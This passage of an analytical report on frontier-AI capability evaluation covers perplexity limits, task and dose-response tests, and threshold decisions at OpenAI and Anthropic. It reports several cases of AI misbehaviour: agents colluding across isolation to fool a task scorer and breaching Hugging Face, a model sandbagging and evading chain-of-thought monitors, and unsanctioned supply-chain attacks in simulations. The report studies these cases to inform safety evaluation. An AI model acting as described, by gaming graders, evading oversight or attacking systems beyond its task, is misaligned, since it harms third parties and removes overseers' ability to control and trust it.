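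Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected that developers usually report one perplexity for a mixture of many kinds of writing, and built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures 546 kinds of English and code separately. OpenAI's main figure, by contrast, covers only code, which is close to the skills a cyber attack needs but far from virology. Adding a large amount of biological data to the training might hardly change that figure. Separate scores for dangerous fields would help, but they would still measure how well a model predicts text, not whether anyone can do the work.

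### Gains outside pretraining

Perplexity also misses most of what happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz says the measure therefore leaves out at least half of what matters.

Mowshowitz points out that on OpenAI's own graph, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally dangerous. Yet GPT-5.5 can complete AISI's 32-step attack, which no model had done before 2026.

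Falling perplexity can therefore be a reason to test more, but steady perplexity doesn't justify testing less. A strict limit might even cause perplexity to miss more of a model's capabilities, because a company that had reached the limit could spend its money on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead. Pachocki and Altman both ask for measurements besides perplexity, and these would have to include tests of the finished model with its tools.

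### Comparing developers

A shared limit requires figures that are comparable across companies. Developers train on different data, and a model that has seen a lot of code similar to the test set will predict the test set better without being more capable in general. Developers also split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another into 200, the second has fewer tokens to predict, but each contains more information. A log-perplexity of 0.80 for the first and 1.00 for the second would mean they predicted the file equally well.

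Testers can correct for differences between tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) by dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for an open-source evaluation tool, describes how to do this when comparing two models. The correction does not account for differences in training data.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, supported OpenAI's initiative and, with OpenAI's permission, ran Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* gives the result as 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. One company can thus score its model on another's text, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Suleyman does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable. OpenAI's code may also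 resemble OpenAI's training data more than Microsoft's, which would make Microsoft's model look weaker than it is.

Even comparisons among OpenAI's own models are in some doubt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If it did not, and the new tokenizer splits code into fewer pieces, the later models would look worse than they are, which would explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

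The last of the four weaknesses Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity. It can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.3, the same step would remove only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability near the floor. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow larger gains in ability at each step, at the stage when people understood the models least.

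Companies now want to report low perplexity, but a limit would also give those approaching it a reason to want a higher figure, which they could get by leaving text like the test set out of their training data. An independent body could make this harder by keeping the test text secret and measuring the models itself. *Perplexity*, the guide to this measurement in UK AISI's Inspect software, says that the scorers need the probabilities a model assigns to the text it is given, and that these are available from only two of the services Inspect can connect to. Outsiders can score an open-weight model on their own machines, but at present they would need a closed model's developer to give them access to the base model, which companies rarely release.

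## Choosing between the two kinds of test

Task tests and dose-response tests can use the same model, tasks and software, so an evaluator may run one kind and draw a conclusion that only the other could support. The table shows how they differ.

| | Task test | Dose-response test |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can the model, or a person using it, complete this task? | How does the effect change as the amount rises? |
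| What the evaluator varies | Nothing when the model works alone; access to the model in an uplift trial | Attempts, tokens, money, number of agents or exposure |
| Unit of result | A success rate at a stated budget, or the gap between two groups | A slope, or the amount that produces a given effect |
| Where the threshold comes from | The threat model, usually the success rate at the bottleneck that would make the harm too likely | The most an actor could spend, or the most harm people will accept |
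| Sample needed | One verified success to rule a capability in, often hundreds of failures to rule it out | Several amounts across the plausible range, with enough tasks or people at each |
| Costliest error | Missing a capability that the model has | Trusting the curve beyond the amounts tested |
| What a null result means | The success rate is probably below some limit under the test's conditions | The effect is too small to detect within the range tested |

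The threshold for a task test describes an ability. Gekker and colleagues say it could be a test score, the number of flaws a model finds from a given list, or performance at high-school level. A dose-response test needs a limit on an amount, so somebody has to decide how much money or time a plausible attacker has.

A null result on either kind of test does not prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

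### One cyber task, tested both ways

Suppose a model completes a cyber task in 2 percent of attempts, and each attempt costs $200 (both figures are invented). An evaluator who runs the task once has a 98 percent chance of recording a failure. The repeated-attempts formula gives the chance that the model succeeds at least once in several attempts, which is higher than 2 percent.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost |
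|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $200 |
| 12 | 22% | $2,400 |
| 35 | 51% | $7,000 |
| 150 | 95% | $30,000 |

If a model succeeds in about 2 percent of runs, an evaluator using a task test needs about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed. A dose-response test measures the same ability by how much an attacker would have to spend. At $200 a run, a 50 percent chance of success costs about $7,000. With a stronger model that succeeded half the time, the attacker would have the same chance for $200, and would be almost certain to succeed if he spent the full $7,000.

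The scoring rule can determine whether a test reveals a dangerous capability. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. A model that has a 2 percent chance of solving a task on each run would meet this threshold about 0.4 percent of the time. The rule is sensible for tracking progress from one model to the next, but a lucky success is enough for an attacker.

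According to *CT0* (2026), OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) score cyber tasks more generously, by whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, estimated from 16 runs. The 2 percent model would score 22 percent on that measure. *CT0* accepts such figures as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects that they aren't comparable with single-attempt scores, and that without a stated budget a score measures the budget as much as the model.

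### When attempts can replace ability

An attacker can make up for a weak model with more attempts only if each attempt takes little time and money, failures go unnoticed, and he can tell when one succeeds. We assumed all three in the cyber example.

The effect of being noticed is easy to underestimate. Let p be the chance of success on each attempt, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. If he continues until he either succeeds or loses access, his overall chance is:

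chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 2 percent and d at 10 percent, the attacker's chance of success is 17 percent, however much money he has. If only 1 percent of failures get him shut out, his chance rises to 67 percent. A defender who notices failures can therefore limit the danger from a weak model even if attempts cost almost nothing. The same defender helps much less against a model that succeeds half the time, because the attacker's chance at d = 10 percent is then 91 percent.

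The ability to recognize a right answer matters just as much. Suppose an attacker collects 35 answers, each with a 2 percent chance of being right. If he cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and can act on only one, his chance of choosing a right one is still 2 percent.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. In AISI's study, models could resubmit answers within a run, but on four of the five non-cyber benchmarks, at least 92 percent of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. When the researchers split a fixed token budget among ten separate runs instead of spending it on one long run, average success rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66 to 72 percent on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks that need longer work. Some of the newest models did worse with the split budget. An evaluator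 who tests only short, separate attempts may therefore understate what a model can do with the same budget.

The conditions are much harder to meet in a laboratory. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of completing a procedure, and each attempt takes three months and $20,000 of materials (again invented figures). Thirty-five attempts one after another would take almost nine years and cost $700,000. Repeated orders for materials might attract attention, and he might not know whether a sample was what he wanted. He needs a better chance on each attempt, which is what an uplift trial measures.

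These obstacles depend on the actor as well as the field. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect only bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 that worked. This success rate of about 5 percent would be far too low for someone making one attempt every three months, but it was good enough for an expert team with specially trained models, DNA synthesis and the capacity to screen many candidates. A threat model with a well-equipped laboratory as its actor may therefore need a test with many attempts, even if one with a novice does not.

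### Many agents working together

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the conditions apply when many copies of a model make the attempts. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cyber tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

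Each attempt took little time. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Agents also shared the risk of failure. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information, and agents acting as recruiters looked for participants with little budget left.

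Monitoring caught some of the failures, but for a long time this had no consequences. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own automated monitoring later detected the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the same model poses different risks in evaluation and in production at the same company, depending on who is monitoring it and whether they act.

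The agents could recognise some successes, such as gaining access to a machine, which they could confirm and report to the others. But they did not recognise that they had found a way to achieve their main aim, which was to fool the program that scored their tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they could produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the answers would have worked, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

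That shared mistake also shows why the repeated-attempts formula fits communicating agents badly. They can all fail for the same reason, which makes a thousand attempts worth far fewer independent ones. Sharing progress can also greatly raise their chance of success. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success. A lone agent completes it 0.1 percent of the time, and 100 isolated agents have about a 10 percent chance that at least one will. If 33 agents instead all try the first step, and all move on to the next whenever any of them succeeds, their chance of completing the attack is 91 percent. They try individual steps at most 99 times in total, which is fewer than the isolated agents typically do.

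METR judged that the agents reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. It cautioned that it had not measured how hard the milestones were, and that much of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them. An evaluator could test whether coordination helps by giving the same total budget to one agent, to many isolated agents and to many agents that can communicate. Comparing the last two would show what communication adds, which single-agent runs cannot show, however many are done.

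According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol drove most of the activity in the incident. METR reports that OpenAI calls it a "highly-persistent" model. A persistent model makes more attempts without being told to, so the number of attempts depends partly on the model. A test that always stops after a fixed number of attempts will not show this tendency.

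### Faster AI research

In AI research, the conditions hold for some kinds of work but not others. An agent can often test a small change to a training program cheaply, while a full training run for a leading model is very expensive. The agents don't need to hide failed experiments, since the company wants them to experiment. Recognising success is harder, because a small drop in error on held-out text is easy to measure but may be due to chance or may disappear in a larger model.

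Suppose one change in 50 really helps, and agents try 150 changes. They will probably find at least one good change, and on average three. But if their check approves 5 percent of the useless changes, it will also let through about seven of those. More experiments would add good and bad changes in the same proportion, so the company would need a better check rather than more agents.

Choosing which questions to study is harder still, because the result may take months to judge. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and a thousand similar designs would mainly have added to the staff's review work. An evaluator can therefore use a dose-response test for routine experiments, varying the number of agents and measuring how many confirmed improvements they produce, but needs a task test graded by experts for research judgement. Evaluators need both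 tests for thresholds that cover both an agent's ability and the pace of research, such as OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

### Ordering every test on one scale

An evaluator with several dangers to test must also decide how to divide the budget among them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model for this kind of decision. The model places every test on a single scale of severity, from mild to extreme. It assumes that evaluators know how sensitive their tests are at each level, and that an AI system always fails tests above its true level. The evaluator estimates the danger as the highest level at which the system passes any test, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

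Suppose the danger threshold is at level T and a new model's true level is y, somewhere above it. The evaluator misses the crossing only if every test between T and y fails to detect the danger. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at all those levels, then:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−k × (y − T))

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report. The table gives the chance that evaluators haven't detected that models crossed the threshold by the time models reach level 10. The last row uses a threshold of 8 to illustrate their point that a higher threshold can fall where testing is weak.

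| Design of the tests | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| The same fall, with the threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

The last row shows that good tests for mild dangers don't help if the threshold lies beyond them. The second row shows that a shorter average delay before detection doesn't always mean a better testing programme. With the less sensitive tests, the average delay falls from about 1.5 levels to 1.27 when the severe tests get worse, because the average includes only the crossings that evaluators eventually detect, and they now miss many of the late ones.

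Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's limited budget between severe tests and tests near the current frontier, though they give no exact ratio. If evaluators test only just above the current estimate, their error grows over time, because an estimate that is already too low determines where they test next. If they test only at the threshold, they may see nothing until a model crosses it, and so have no earlier trend to learn from and no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues also warn against delay, because evaluators who start late must build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

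Dose-response curves and milestone scores show movement near the frontier, while severe task tests check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Repeating a task test makes it more sensitive. If a model completes a task 2 percent of the time, a single run will almost certainly miss the capability, but 150 runs will probably detect it.

The single scale is much less convincing when the dangers differ in kind. Bova and colleagues suppose that more severe dangers are generally harder for models to achieve, and cite some support from evaluators. But a more severe danger is not always harder, as CSIS's gates illustrate, so a model may pass a severe test while still failing milder ones. A single level also can't describe a model that is excellent at breaking into networks but poor at giving laboratory advice.

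Other researchers object to single numbers more generally. *Frontier Lag* (2026) acknowledges that any single index of AI progress reduces many dimensions to one. *FUSE* (2026) measures a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harm in the answers it does give. It does not add the scores together because the units differ and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

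A severity scale also doesn't account for the amount of use. A model that writes phishing messages stays at the same level whether ten people use it or ten million. The scale doesn't show combinations either, although Bova and colleagues say that the greatest risks come from agents with several dangerous capabilities at once, such as long-range planning and the ability to collude. They also concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, partly because real tests can give false successes. A single false success can inflate an estimate based on the highest success. If an evaluator runs 20 tests above a model's true level and each has a 2 percent chance of a false success, there is a 33 percent chance of at least one.

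A better use of the model is to draw a separate scale for each threat model, with its own actor and its own bottleneck. The advice to balance severe tests with frontier tests then applies within each scale. Dividing money between biology and cyber tests still requires judging how likely and how harmful each threat is, and ranking test results can't replace that judgement.

### Which test to run

The three conditions lead to a procedure that an evaluator can follow for each threat model.

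1. Specify the actor, the harm from one success, and the money, time and materials the actor has. If one success would do limited harm and people can already cause that harm, run a dose-response test that varies the amount of use.
2. If one success could be catastrophic, check whether this actor can make attempts cheaply, fail without being stopped and recognise a success. If any of these is clearly impossible, run a task test with the number of attempts the actor could realistically make. Spend most of the effort on elicitation and on the bottleneck.
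3. If all three are possible, or the evaluator cannot tell, repeat the task test at several budgets, up to the most the actor could spend. Report the success rate at each budget and the cost of even odds.
4. If the actor could use many agents at once, vary their number and whether they can communicate, while keeping the total budget the same.

Testing at several budgets does not require a full set of runs for each one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes applying lower budgets to completed runs, counting a success only if the model reached it before the lower limit. One set of runs at the largest budget then gives results for every smaller budget. However, a model might work differently from the start if it is told it has little time, so an evaluator should check a few of the lower budgets with fresh runs.

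In AISI's study, the researchers note that the high-budget end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve, while the low-budget end shows how accessible a capability is to attackers with little money. They also advise separating newly solved tasks from old tasks solved more reliably. Newly solved tasks may mean that a larger budget got the model past a bottleneck, while greater reliability means that an attacker needs fewer attempts. More spending does not always help. In *Beyond Success Rate*, success on a set of attack puzzles rose with the budget, but on a set of defensive investigations the most expensive runs did not necessarily score highest.

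An evaluator should also repeat the calculation when prices change, even if the model stays the same. If the cost of an attempt falls from $200 to $20, the cost of a 50 percent chance of success on the 2 percent task falls from $7,000 to $700, which many more people can afford. Shah and colleagues point out that developers cannot run evaluations constantly. An evaluator who has already measured the success rate can update the cost of an attack without running the test again, and save new runs for when the model, its tools or the number of agents that can work together changes.

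## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Capability test results seldom all agree. A model may pass one biology test and fail another, or take over a practice network that had no defenders. Someone still has to decide whether to treat the model as having crossed a threshold, because that decision determines which safeguards it needs.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can decide whether the model has reached either level or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.

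The group also considers each test's reliability and any other evidence. The framework has no rule for how many tests a model must pass. This flexibility helps when a test turns out to be faulty, but it also prevents outsiders from working out the decision from the scores.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but only the full board can reverse management's decisions or order a different course.

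The process now covers internal use as well as releases. In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public.

### Biology results that disagree

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether Astra had reached the High level in biology. OpenAI tested the model with four sets of questions about laboratory work. Astra refused to answer some questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

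| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test only because of the adjustment. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach 80 percent, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. That seems likely, since it was right on 38 of the 44 it answered, but it may have refused the hardest ones. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as the framework calls for, would have given a clearer result.

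OpenAI counted passes on three of four tests but noted that two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, adding that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, including one on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest when predicting whether altered virus shells would form properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, nearly the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical.

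This negative finding depends heavily on expert judgement. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of the tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. Experts can reasonably say that a higher score would be more worrying, but nobody has measured how scores on these tests relate to the ability to design a dangerous pathogen.

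Two older tests show how unreliable such evidence can be. In one, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five, without being told that each set contained exactly one. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20 percent by guessing, not far below the 30 percent threshold. The other test used a second AI model's predictions as the right answers, so a model could score well by making the same mistakes as that model. OpenAI is retiring both tests.

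Sandbagging is a more serious problem for any negative finding. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught less than 11 percent of the questions on which Astra underperformed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions here, so the result isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests, but OpenAI might not have noticed if it had.

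SecureBio tested Astra independently before its release, including a version that did not refuse biology requests. Its results were also mixed. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the Virology Capabilities Test, but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another set of questions. These results support OpenAI's view that Astra was not a large advance in biology, though SecureBio did not directly test whether it crossed the Critical threshold.

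### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from suspicion to a formal designation in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

OpenAI began adding safeguards without waiting for a firmer answer. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

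On 18 August, OpenAI was still describing its evidence as preliminary. By then, its new monitoring already had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

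The strongest evidence came from long tests on real software, which OpenAI's security experts supervised. The experts could step in for safety and check the results but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. The model could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of a task. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

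Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. It saw Astra find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, and judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser test, for example, the testers had switched off a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

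The two sets of results may differ because OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, or because OpenAI let Astra work for longer or with more subagents. In either case, the evidence strongly supports one part of the Critical definition, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software without human help. The evidence is weaker on whether Astra can do this in "many" critical systems and for flaws of every severity, because OpenAI described full successes against only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI based the designation on the evidence as a whole, not on a particular score.

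Even so, the designation was more than a precaution, because OpenAI had verified successes on tasks close to the one in the definition. In biology, it had only scores on written questions. AISI's later results on Zero Energy also support the designation, although the setup error in that test limits what they show.

### Safeguards for a Critical model

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It had already stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until new safety and security requirements were in place on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. A company that uses "cannot rule out" as an intermediate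 stage can prepare its safeguards before the strictest rule formally applies. This is reasonable if the safeguards come first, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the order of events.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with safeguards against people using the model for attacks and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access to vetted defenders later. To limit unauthorised actions, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

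The monitor has gaps. OpenAI cannot automatically pause some requests sent through its API, because the system cannot link them into a single conversation. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the most important facts about the release. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

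Tests of the model's behaviour also disagree. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations. A model's good behaviour in one simulated setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another. AISI published its result more than three weeks after the release, too late to influence the original decision.

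### Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has made a similar split decision in biology. In its recent system cards, it treats a model as having reached the CB-1 threshold (help with known weapons) but not CB-2 (help with novel weapons), and these two findings need different evidence.

The relevant evidence for CB-1 is what people with basic training can do with the model's help. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, no participant produced a complete virology protocol. This result alone would not show that a model had reached CB-1, but it would not rule it out either, because another group or a longer trial might have done better. When the evidence leaves both possibilities open, it is safer to treat the model as having reached CB-1.

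That trial provides little evidence about CB-2, which in its current wording concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. An evaluator would need evidence for every stage of the work to show that it could, but could rule this out by finding one essential stage at which the model clearly falls short, provided that elicitation was good. A negative finding is therefore easier to support under the current wording than under the older one.

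Outside checks of such trials have been incomplete. An outside grader, such as Deloitte in the Claude Opus 4 trial, can make the scores fairer without checking whether the company's passing level makes sense.

### Precautionary designations

A precautionary designation is when a company applies a threshold's safeguards without having shown that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out the danger. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

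The argument for doing this is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, L the expected loss if it does and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. Adding them is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost $100 million and that, if the model has the dangerous capability, the expected loss without them is $10 billion. The safeguards are then worth adding if the probability that the model has the capability is above 1 percent. An evaluator who is 95 percent sure that it doesn't still leaves a 5 percent chance that it does, which is five times the break-even probability. Waiting for proof would be a mistake here, especially since a laboratory trial can take more than a year. Real safeguards prevent only part of the loss, which raises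 the break-even probability, but the same reasoning applies.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests refused may be much higher for a biologist whose work resembles the dangerous cases.

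A less visible drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the label what anyone has shown. OpenAI applied the "High" label in biology as a precaution to both ChatGPT agent in 2025 and Astra more than a year later, although the models differ greatly. The wording can also become firmer than the evidence. In one part of the system card, OpenAI states that Astra reaches the High level in biology, but in another it says it is treating the model as High and that further studies might change this. Someone who reads only the summary would think OpenAI had established the capability.

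Even a label based on strong evidence is a poor guide to how a company will use the model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that on 27 October, eight weeks after Astra's designation, OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level. The model had the protections built for Astra and was available to ordinary paying subscribers at half the price of a comparable older model. OpenAI suggested using it to process invoices. It still recommends Astra for the most complex programming, so the two models differ in capability despite sharing a label.

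Precautionary labels also weaken the incentive to find out more. Once a company has added the safeguards for High, an expensive laboratory trial that confirms the capability won't change them, and one that finds no uplift may not be convincing enough to justify removing them. Companies can reduce this problem by reporting separately what the tests showed, which safeguards apply, and what evidence would change the decision. This would let them keep the safeguards without claiming more than they know.

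### A checklist for reading an evaluation report

A reader can use these questions to judge a company's claim that a model has, or has not, crossed a threshold.

| Item | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What harm could follow, and how severe would it be? | The report gives only a subject, such as biology |
| Actor | Who would cause the harm, and with what skills and money? | It refers only to "malicious users" |
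| Baseline | What could that actor do without the model? | It compares the model only with the previous one |
| Task | Does the test cover the step that stops the actor? | Written questions stand in for physical work |
| Elicitation | Did testers remove refusals and provide good tools and a realistic budget? | A refusal counts as inability |
| Number of runs | How many attempts did the model or the participants make, and how many succeeded? | The report says that the model failed but not how often it tried |
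| Passing level | Did the company set the level before it saw the results? | The level first appears next to the score |
| Remaining barriers | What would still stop someone who had the model's help? | The conclusion relies on a barrier that nobody tested |
| Independent checks | Who tested the model, with what access, and what did they find? | The report names outside testers but leaves out their results |

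If a company reports that a model has a capability, the most important questions are whether the success was genuine and whether the task resembles the feared outcome. The number of runs matters less. If the company reports that a model lacks a capability, the most important questions are how many runs the testers did, how well they elicited the model's abilities, and whether they could have detected sandbagging.

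OpenAI's cyber finding for Astra is strong on the task and on elicitation, because experts watched the model attack real software with a large budget. It is weaker on the passing level, because the definition requires success against "many" systems but gives no number. For the High level in biology, the actor and baseline are clear, but the evaluation uses written questions in place of work that a person would have to do by hand.

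Readers should also compare each report with the previous one. If a company has replaced a test, its new results may not be comparable with the old ones. OpenAI published Astra's scores on the two biology tests it was retiring and explained the tests' flaws, so readers can judge whether the change was justified.
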